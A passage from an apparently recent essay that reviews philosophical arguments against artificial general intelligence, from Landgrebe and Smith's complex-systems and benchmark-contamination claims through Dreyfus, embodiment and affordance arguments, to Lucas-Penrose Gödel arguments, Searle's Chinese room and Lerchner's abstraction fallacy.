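Rapaport is a little unfair to take Landgrebe and Smith to demand a perfect model, since their book, as Simon quotes it, calls a model adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. The disagreement is then about the purpose. A model that gives sensible answers to the questions a person gets at work might not need the extraordinary accuracy required to predict exactly what that person will say next Tuesday.

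In a review for *Dialectica*, Simon (2023) illustrates this distinction with hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach the coast, but they can simulate storms that behave like typical hurricanes. AGI requires something like the second, a new example of general intelligence, while uploading a particular person's mind might require the first. His 2024 paper adds a comparison with the drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though the machines could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

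Engineers might also create such an intelligence without being able to describe it, just as evolution produced the brain without a model of it. No linguist has written down all the rules of English, yet training on text produces programs whose sentences are nearly always grammatical. Landgrebe and Smith accept this example and call LLMs perfectly computable partial models, but deny that any training process could produce a model of the whole of human intelligence. Saba objects more generally that people can build systems they can't model, such as a program that rewrites itself while it runs.

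### Sun cream and an umbrella

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence partly as the ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". People do this every day, but a child has seen only a finite sample of the past. The ancestors whose survival shaped the child's brain saw a longer stretch of it, but that was finite too. If a finite sample can't prepare a neural network for new situations, it is hard to see how it prepared the child.

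One possible answer is that new situations have enough in common with old ones for learning to carry over. That is surely part of how people cope, but machines could use the same similarities. Landgrebe and Smith would rather say that the brain doesn't rely on computed predictions at all, because it is itself a complex system and interacts with its surroundings directly. This view is consistent and compatible with materialism, but it doesn't identify anything the brain does that a computer couldn't do in some other way. It also makes the argument from distribution shift largely unnecessary, since machines would fail because they are the wrong kind of system, not because they learn from the past.

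Simon questions how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both sun cream and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters sometimes elect con men. People get by with rough rules rather than mastering such systems, and a computer can follow rough rules too.

He also doubts that complexity separates brains from computers as clearly as the argument requires. Training a neural network is non-ergodic too, because the network can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never visit the others. Training is also sometimes close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network is still only a very long equation, but then they would have to explain why an equation produced by such a process can't be intelligent.

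So the argument is strong against copying a particular brain but weak against AGI. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that anything able to cope as well as people do must contain an adequate model of a complex system. People are an obvious counterexample, since they cope with the weather even though nobody's brain contains an adequate model of it.

### Leaked questions and a prediction

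Critics of Landgrebe and Smith most often point to what AI can already do. Landgrebe and Smith answer that benchmark scores are poor evidence of this. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models had reported scores of nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It had also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor that includes private code, when it was released, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also harder.

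Landgrebe and Smith cite similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid wrong options from a multiple-choice test, some models could guess what they were, presumably because they had seen the test before. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model in a popular ranking and published only the best. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

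Most of this criticism is fair, but some of the flawed programming tests made scores too low by rejecting correct solutions. The criticism also applies much less to results that don't depend on a benchmark, such as the first proof of a theorem.

Landgrebe and Smith say that bad benchmarks don't confirm their thesis, because a faulty instrument can't show that what it was meant to measure is absent. They also acknowledge that models still achieve some success, though less, on tests designed to prevent leaks.

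They predict that test results will show that machines will not become intelligent, provided evaluators keep the test material out of the training data, renew it continuously, and draw it from non-ergodic processes. Their reason is that models can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, that reason is already wrong, because almost every long paragraph that an LLM reads or writes is new, and so were this autumn's AI proofs in mathematics. Those who give that reason could fairly answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is not the kind of material they meant. Recent models scored near chance at judging research proposals, which fits their prediction better, though that was one small test.

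An earlier prediction by Landgrebe and Smith has held up poorly. Their 2019 paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue. Three years later ChatGPT was conversing with the public on almost any subject. Because the paper referred to mastering dialogue "in its full generality", they can still say that no machine has done it, but they could say the same of nearly any future system. Their new prediction would be a much better test of their theory if it specified a task that people can do without preparation but machines will still be unable to do in, say, 2040.

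## Does general intelligence need a body, tacit knowledge or life?

Landgrebe and Smith think that AGI will fail for lack of the right mathematics. An older line of criticism, which began in the 1960s, holds that AGI is impossible because computers lack a body, an upbringing among other people, the many skills that people have but could never explain, or life. Programs were very different then, so how well each argument applies today depends largely on the kind of machine it is about.

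### Rules for riding a bicycle

A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) cites the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's calculation that, for a given angle of lean, the curve has to be a quarter as tight at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it would not help them ride. Tacit knowledge is Polanyi's term for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words.

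Hubert Dreyfus presented tacit knowledge as a problem for AI. The RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, hired him as a consultant in 1964. His scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), listed three human abilities that programs lacked: staying vaguely aware of things at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He expanded the report into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

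At the time, programming a computer usually meant writing down facts and rules for it, but Dreyfus thought skilled people do not work from rules. A beginner at chess may follow the rule never to give up a queen for a pawn, but an expert knows when to break it. A programmer could add a second rule about when to break the first, but the second will have exceptions too. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this endless series of rules because their bodies and their shared way of life make some things stand out as relevant before they start to reason. He and his brother Stuart also noticed that experts who try to state their rules usually describe how a less skilled person would do the job.

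Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based programs. Brey (2001) recalls the forecasts Dreyfus was arguing against. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any human task by 1985, and Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that AI would reach all its important goals within a generation. Neither forecast came true, and the expert systems of the 1980s ran into much the same problems that Dreyfus had described.

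His own forecast is harder to judge. In 1965 he wrote that major progress in two of the four areas of intelligent activity would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. That rules out AGI on a digital computer, but not on every possible machine. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two rival schools of AI, one that used logic to solve problems and one that used statistics to imitate the way neurons learn. The second school produced today's neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain but run on digital computers.

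In 2007 Dreyfus said that he had won and that the other side had given up. Five years later, neural networks learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

People most often say that events proved him wrong about chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, checked the record and found that much of that story is false.

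Dreyfus wrote that one particular chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. Newsweek misreported this in 1997 as a claim that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus lost a game in 1967 to a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) points out that he called himself a rank amateur. His opponents still mocked him for the loss, and Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, followed the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess" with "Nor Can Dreyfus".

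The day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Dreyfus said on television that he had always considered chess a formal game, which computers could in principle play at championship level. His 1965 report only partly supports this. In it he wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess, but he also classified chess as an "uncomputable" game, meaning uncomputable in practice.

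In Martin and Williams's reconstruction, Dreyfus reached that verdict by elimination. A computer could not examine every line of play, because there are at least 10^120 possible games. Nobody knew a mathematical shortcut for chess like the one for nim, a game played with matchsticks. The remaining option was to program rules of thumb for picking out promising moves and examine only those. Dreyfus expected this to fail because he thought experts do not rely on rules to sense which moves are promising.

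Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of those games came up, the program rated moves higher if strong players had often chosen them and won. It could therefore use the judgement of experts who might have been unable to explain their choices. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked this possibility, and they see a similarity to ChatGPT, which also learns from records of what people have done.

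They are slightly too generous to Dreyfus, because Deep Blue also relied heavily on selective search and programmed rules of thumb, the approach he had written off. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Dreyfus was right that Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer champion within ten years was far too early, since it took forty. But he wrongly assumed that the methods he knew about were the only ones, and Rapaport objected to the same assumption in Landgrebe and Smith.

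### Computers that are "not in the world"

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, argues that Dreyfus's case survives machine learning, though he concedes a good deal of it at the start. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from 150,000 human games and then by playing earlier versions of itself. Go experts rely on knowledge they often can't put into words beyond saying that a position has "good shape", so Fjelland accepts that computers can handle tacit knowledge. But he objects that they do so only in closed, idealised settings and are not in the world that people live in.

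He argues mainly from causality. Intelligence like ours, he says, requires knowing what causes what, and the only way to learn that is to change one thing and see what else changes. He thinks computers can't do this because they have no bodies, so they are left with correlations, which can mislead. Google once estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, but its model was probably tracking winter as well as flu, and in 2013 it reported twice as many visits to the doctor as the US health authorities did.

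The flu example is a fair warning about correlations, but a system can intervene without having a body. A coding agent intervenes when it changes one line of a program and runs it again, as does a system that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by trying moves. People also often learn about causes without intervening. Fjelland himself describes how researchers investigated smoking and lung cancer by comparing people who had the disease with people who did not, because they could not tell one group to start smoking and wait thirty years.

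Current models may still be weak at causal reasoning. Subhomoy Bakshi, an attorney in New Delhi, reviews the evidence up to early 2026 in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). Bakshi reports that leading models were close to perfect on questions about correlation, but clearly worse on questions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise. Their scores also dropped when researchers renamed the variables. This criticism, like LeCun's or Marcus's, is about particular models.

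Fjelland also tested Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, by asking whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It gave an acceptable answer and called the question dumb, but could not say why, which Fjelland thought any child could do. He concluded that computers fail because they are not in the world. However, Mitsuku worked from hand-written patterns, like the programs Dreyfus was criticising in 1972. Today's chatbots, which also lack bodies, can explain what is odd about the question.

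A better example comes from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist sees one terrified patient after another, and they all get worse despite every effort, because the office is in Buchenwald. That fact explains the patients better than brain chemistry could, and Fjelland is right that understanding people depends on such context. But his readers learn the fact from a sentence, and a model trained on text can use the same sentence. Fjelland would say that readers understand it because they also live in the world and can partly imagine the camp. Perhaps that is necessary to feel some of what the patients felt, but giving the right explanation seems to require much less.

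### The violinist's secret

Peter Denning, a computer scientist, thinks that AI has been on the wrong track since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that intelligence could exist without a body. Denning, in *Turing's Mistake*, a book announced in 2026, argues that machines can never have tacit knowledge. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of it:

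- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture

Denning argues that computers will not reach human-level intelligence because it needs tacit knowledge, which they cannot process. Denning calls this the "representation problem". A computer can only process what has a physical form it can recognise, such as a string of bits. Tacit knowledge cannot take such a form, because we can't explain it or even say what we would measure in the body to find it.

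Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, but they still did not give expert systems enough background to perform like experts. Few experiments have supported Dreyfus so clearly. Cyc's history suggests that people cannot write down their common sense, but Denning's argument also requires that machines cannot acquire it in any other way.

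He says, correctly, that a virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. But a digital recording captures the sound of the performance, and a neural network trained on thousands of recordings can learn regularities that neither the violinist nor the programmer could state. Pupils similarly develop their own tacit knowledge by imitating, practising and hearing what went wrong, rather than by receiving the teacher's directly.

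Denning partly accepts this, since he expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read. If so, machines can have tacit knowledge, though it may differ from ours. That difference could matter a great deal for safety, one of his main concerns, but it matters less for whether AGI will arrive, because most definitions require only that a machine can do what people do. He adds that a robot could not grasp how the violinist feels while playing, but that is a question about consciousness.

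His argument has more force against models trained only on text. Nobody has written down exactly how hard to press a bow, so such a model has little to learn it from. Developers can respond by also training models on sound, video and recorded movements.

The bookseller's description of *Turing's Mistake* says that machines can "never" know tacit knowledge, but its next sentence predicts only that those who seek AGI "have a long wait ahead".

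### Giving it a body

If intelligence needs a body, engineers can build one. A four-legged robot with a neural network can learn to walk by using the forces it senses from the ground, without anyone stating the rules of balance, which is very close to what Polanyi's cyclist does.

Newer robots combine such skills with language. Bakshi describes OpenVLA and pi-0, models that learn from recordings of real robots' movements together with images and instructions. Bakshi accepts that this is real physical experience but objects that it comes in the wrong order. The models learn what "cup" and "gently" mean from text and pictures on the internet before they learn to move, whereas children handle cups long before they can talk about them.

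It isn't obvious why the order should limit what a machine can eventually do. The better evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients who could still reason logically but no longer received certain bodily signals. They made strikingly bad decisions, so human judgement probably does depend on the body. Other kinds of judgement may not, and Bakshi concludes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot have general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence".

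Someone could believe that general intelligence needs a body and still expect AGI. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligence comes from connecting sensors and motors to a real environment. He took this as a reason to build robots, and he considers AGI possible in principle.

### An engine block and a coconut

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman think that robots do not help. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on affordances, a psychologist's term for what the surroundings offer to a being with goals. A step, for example, affords climbing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

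1. A general intelligence must be able to discover new uses for things, like a person who stops a leak with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use cannot be deduced from another.
3. An algorithm can find only what its initial categories already contain or imply.
4. Therefore no algorithm can discover truly new uses, and no algorithm can be a general intelligence.

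Their main example is an engine block. Its makers intended it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. You can't infer from its use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. A planning program could find the coconut trick if it started with the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues do not count this as a discovery, because the answer was implicit in that information.

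They then imagine a robot that wants to open a coconut and has only the engine block. It would succeed only by "blind luck". Moving about at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it cannot know that these properties matter and that having just pushed the block to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer until the last one works.

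This robot knows almost nothing, which makes the task look harder than it is. A person in its place would have years of experience with shells, stones and table corners, and a robot with a model trained on broad experience would have something similar. Any current LLM will suggest smashing the coconut on a corner of the block. Roli and colleagues could reply that the trick was implicit in the training data, but it was also implicit in the person's experience, so this objection would disqualify the person too.

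The third premise also depends on what counts as a category. A camera with a million pixels and 256 shades can produce only a finite set of images, so its makers have in a sense settled in advance everything it can record. Yet that set includes a picture of every use anyone will ever find for an engine block. Limiting the possible signals doesn't determine which patterns a learner will find in them. Roli and colleagues expect this kind of objection and answer that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, which limits what a network can find. That is true, but they don't show that this limit is tighter than the one people inherit from evolution.

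They apply the same reasoning to mathematics and say the decisive insight "is not algorithmic". That was easier to believe in 2022, before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Near the end they compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any given system of rules leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. They point out that mathematicians can carry on regardless, because such statements are "exceedingly rare in practice". If the behaviour that algorithms can't capture were equally rare, a machine could miss all of it and still do everybody's job.

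### Wanting something

Roli and colleagues' deeper reason for pessimism is that nothing matters to the robot, so it can't see what is relevant. In their view, the parts of a living thing continually produce and repair one another, so things can be good or bad for it, and this gives even a bacterium goals of its own. An AI system has only the goals its designers supplied. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) develops this contrast between organisms, which manufacture themselves, and algorithms, which do not. Jaeger was still defending it in July 2026 on the podcast Brain Inspired, where he described the difference as the ability to judge which problems are worth solving.

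*How Organisms Come to Know the World* argues partly from the claim that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from its own internal history. A reply in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* is that LLMs have plenty of internal history, in the gigabytes of settings they acquired in training and in the text of the current conversation. All of this came from outside originally, but so did an animal's genes and experiences.

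AI systems get their final goals from their designers and users, but people don't choose all of their own goals either. Evolution made people feel hunger and want company, and they work out more specific goals from those. An accountant's final goals at work also come from other people. AI agents, too, set themselves intermediate goals when they carry out a long task. A machine that did every job well on request would be AGI by most of the definitions in the surveys, but not by the one Roli and colleagues use, which includes setting one's own goals. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "AGI" means.

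The bacterium is an awkward example for them because it supposedly has the crucial ability that every algorithm lacks, yet it can't do anything we would call general intelligence. Machines without that ability can do a great deal. Life may have been necessary only for intelligence to evolve. Evolution works only on things that survive and reproduce, so it could not have produced intelligence in anything that wasn't alive. That would explain why every generally intelligent being so far has been alive, without implying that engineers can't build one that isn't.

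Roli and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that perhaps no test could distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to adopt the theory, but people who define AGI by what it can do will say it has arrived if a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a general intelligence.

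Their conclusion is also narrower than "never". They say AGI is impossible "within the current algorithmic frame", but they leave open that somebody might build a robot out of living cells that sets its own goals. Even if every step of their argument were right, it would rule out AGI only for programs, including LLMs and the robots they control.

### Twenty-three requirements at once

Bakshi's paper lists 23 "structural constraints" on general intelligence, reduced from thirty by merging those that overlapped. The missing ingredients include a body, causal reasoning, goals of one's own, words that connect to real things, taking part in a culture that builds on earlier generations, and understanding other people's incentives.

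Bakshi argues that none of these constraints reduces to any other, using reasoning from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a computer, so no law about the physics of coins can replace the laws of economics. In the same way, a full account of how words connect to things would not explain how institutions work. Bakshi infers that no single advance in AI can produce AGI, because progress on one constraint is not progress on the rest.

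That inference is doubtful. Vocabulary and arithmetic are different abilities, and neither explains the other, but a good school improves both. Evolution is a single process, and it produced creatures that meet all 23 constraints. A single training method might produce a system that does too, even if how it met each constraint needed a separate explanation.

Bakshi helpfully states what would count against the paper's argument. One prediction fails if a new model improves by similar amounts on robot tasks and on formal reasoning, with the same settings and no special training for either. However, the paper's main example is already out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, and similar models then scored at most about 20% on the second. Bakshi presents this as a pattern that will repeat with each harder benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra almost completed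 the third two months after the paper appeared.

How strongly a list of 23 requirements supports "never" depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. If each requirement had an independent 90% chance of someday being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 9%. At 99% each, it would be 79%. Abilities that cannot be reduced to one another may still tend to arrive together, so their chances may not be independent. The calculation also assumes that every item is necessary. Bakshi admits that this is uncertain for several, especially a body and social intelligence, because humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study. Bakshi also says outright that the paper is not an argument that AGI is impossible.

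## Do Gödel's theorem or consciousness rule out AGI?

Two famous arguments against thinking machines apply to every computer program, whatever hardware or robot it runs on. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from Kurt Gödel's theorem that people can see mathematical truths that a machine must miss. John Searle allows that a program might do everything a person does but denies that it would understand any of it, so he, unlike Lucas and Penrose, does not claim that the machine would fail at anything people can do.

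### "This formula is unprovable"

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check every proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite) and includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Every such system leaves at least one true statement about numbers unproved.

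Gödel encoded formulas as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about proofs. He then constructed a formula that in effect reads "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved it, the formula would be false and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, so the formula is true, because that is what it states.

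Gödel's second theorem follows from the first: a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### The mechanist moves first

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements about numbers that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
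2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would create a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences forever doesn't help either, because that program is itself a finite rule, and Gödel's method works on the enlarged system too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must move first by naming a particular machine, and Lucas then points to the sentence that this machine can't produce.

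### A telephone book full of code

The weak step is the claim that a person can see the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent.

That claim is reasonable for textbook arithmetic, but Lucas needs it to hold for a program that matches everything human mathematicians can do. Putnam (1995), reviewing Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, imagines such a program printed out as a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We might read every line and still be unable to tell whether the program produced only correct proofs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Paul Benacerraf made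 a similar objection in 1967, and Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the program's Gödel sentence. They probably could, but he would still need to know that the sentence is true.

Hilary Putnam had also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, so the theorem sets no limit on it. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes rather than policies, since people usually give up one of two conflicting beliefs when they notice the conflict. That is a fair description of people, but it creates a new problem for his argument because, as Putnam notes in his review, a program imitating them would also have to be able to change its mind, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. The theorem is about systems that never retract a proven statement,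 but mathematicians sometimes do, as in 1890, when Percy Heawood found the error in a proof of the four-colour theorem that had stood for eleven years.

Lucas also argued that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all. That may be so, but it doesn't show that we are consistent.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

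### Penrose supposes that he is F

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, tried to avoid the telephone-book problem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In his version, nobody has to inspect the program. Simplified from Chalmers's summary, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
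3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F and know it, my reasoning is the same as that of F′, so I both can and can't establish the sentence.
6. The supposition was false, and no formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers found this argument much better than Lucas's and saw no quick refutation. He eventually blamed the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, even for a mind that isn't a computer. For example, suppose I am certain that I am never wrong, and I think about the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, I would be wrong, so I conclude that I don't believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so I now believe it and am wrong.

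Penrose (1996) replied that his argument relies only on statements that a particular computation will never stop. "I do not believe this sentence" is not such a statement, so the contradiction doesn't arise. As an example, he described an imaginary oracle that correctly judges every claim that a computation will never stop and can trust itself without contradiction.

The oracle shows that trusting oneself completely isn't always contradictory. However, the oracle is not a computer, and whether people resemble it is what's in dispute. A consistent program that knew its own code could be extremely confident that it was sound, but by Gödel's second theorem it couldn't prove that it was. Under Penrose's argument, then, either people are not such programs or they can't be absolutely certain that they are sound. The second is easy to accept. Penrose warns that science would collapse if mathematical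 reasoning were fundamentally unsound, but reasoning can be sound even if nobody can prove it.

He also doubts that evolution could have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced set theory, which our ancestors never needed. He thinks humans can do set theory because natural selection favoured a general ability to understand. Someone who thinks this ability is an algorithm could give the same explanation.

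*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the formula in Gödel's second theorem demands more than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a more suitable sense. If this is right, machines don't have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose rely on. But this reply depends on accepting a new account of what consistency means, while Putnam's and Chalmers's replies use the usual one.

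### What the machine would miss

Even if Lucas is right, his argument concerns one particular sentence about numbers that a machine can't produce, and that sentence is different for every machine. He admits that the question the machine can't answer is "rather niggling, even trivial", and that machines may outdo people in nearly every other respect. He argues only that a mind and a machine are not the same.

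It is hard to think of a job that would require a machine to prove its own Gödel sentence. If one did, the employer could use a second machine, which may be able to prove that sentence easily. People seem to have similar gaps, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

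Lucas even allows that people might one day build an artificial mind, a system of valves and relays so complicated that it answers its own Gödel question correctly. This would be a second way of bringing minds into the world, besides having children. Most people would call such a system AGI, although Lucas would no longer call it a machine.

Penrose expects a more noticeable failure. He predicted that sufficiently sensitive questions would, at least in most cases, eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding. His argument applies most directly to mathematics, which machines have become very good at. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic recently found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model, and that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long. A program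 called Lean has checked it.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain computation will never stop, which is the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about. The proof makes it harder to believe that the limit he describes will matter in practice. AGI has to match actual mathematicians, while Penrose says his argument is about what mathematicians could understand in principle. The proof doesn't refute him, because a person was involved and he never denied that computers could establish many statements of this kind.

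Some researchers derive limits from Gödel's work without trying to distinguish people from machines. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, explicitly says that it does not aim to do so.

### The man in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

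Supporters of the "systems reply" say that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is less decisive than it looks. If the memorised program did produce understanding, the man might not be aware of it, just as he is unaware of most of what his brain does. The scale of the task also makes our intuitions about such a system unreliable. At one operation a second, the man would need about 3,500 years to do what the Sikkas' small Llama model did with a single 17-token prompt.

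The "robot reply" is that the symbols lack meaning because the room is cut off from the world. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, it could connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols he doesn't understand, and that he wouldn't know if the symbols he sent out moved the robot's arms. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that adding a camera automatically creates understanding. It is less convincing against someone who combines the robot reply with the "systems reply" and says that the robot as a whole understands.

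Even if Searle wins both exchanges, the room still gives perfect answers, as his argument requires. If the man could handle legal questions or software bugs equally well, the room would do the work of an excellent lawyer or programmer, though more slowly.

Chalmers distinguishes simulating human behaviour from producing awareness. On his reading, Penrose thinks computation can do neither, while Searle may accept that it can simulate behaviour. Chalmers thinks it can do both.

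### One set of voltages, several melodies

A recent version of the argument comes from Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), the paper was downloaded more than 28,000 times in six weeks and states that it doesn't represent the company's views. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues roughly as follows:

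1. Physical processes, such as changing voltages in a chip, don't come divided into symbols.
2. They count as computation only when somebody groups them into a finite set of symbols and gives those symbols meaning.
3. Only a being with experiences, which Lerchner calls a "mapmaker", can do this.
4. Computation therefore depends on experience, so it can't be what produces experience.

In Lerchner's main example, a device steps through a fixed series of voltages. The voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices, depending on how we read them. Nothing in the voltages determines which reading is right. Lerchner also compares AI to a computer simulation of photosynthesis, which can be perfectly accurate without making any sugar.

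The melody example shows that what symbols are *about* can depend on an observer. But many people who think a program could be conscious believe that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects inside the machine, which doesn't change when somebody relabels the voltages. A chip that multiplies numbers also has to respond correctly to any numbers it receives, which rules out most arbitrary interpretations.

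Lerchner's other main point is that a transistor switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. The same seems true of a neuron, which fires when its own voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that in a living brain, experience is part of the physical process itself. That may be so, but then we need to know which physical processes include experience. Lerchner says we can settle the question about AI without a complete theory of consciousness, yet identifying those processes seems to be part of what such a theory would have to do.

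*Computation Enables Action*, a reply to Lerchner on the forum LessWrong, calls it absurd to say that conscious AI is impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, largely agrees with Lerchner but traces the main ideas to earlier work, including Searle's.

Lerchner doesn't conclude that AGI is impossible. He expects highly capable AGI to be a "non-sentient tool" and sees this as good news, because people wouldn't have to worry about its welfare. The comparison with photosynthesis also doesn't apply to most work, because a program that simulates an accountant's calculations produces real accounts, whereas simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar.

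### AGI that understands nothing

Whether these arguments rule out AGI depends on how it is defined. Most of the surveys define it by performance. Under such definitions, Searle's and Lerchner's arguments don't rule out AGI, and Lucas's would do so only if the required tasks included recognizing that the Gödel sentence is true.

If AGI requires understanding or experience, Searle's and Lerchner's arguments would exclude any system that is supposed to qualify just by running the right program. Penrose uses "intelligence" this way. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate Sir Roger Penrose claims "AI will not be conscious"* reports his view that "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer because there is no intelligence without consciousness. By that standard, a machine could do every job in the world and still not count as AGI.

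Even then, the conclusion would apply only to programs, not to all artificial systems. Searle thought that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could understand, and Lerchner and Bishop leave open that people could build something conscious out of the right physical processes. Penrose believes that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate, but his argument doesn't show that engineers could never use that physics. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) draws on the Chinese room and Gödel's theorem to argue that current neural networks will never become AGI, however large they get, and then outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need.

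### Reasons that nobody asked for

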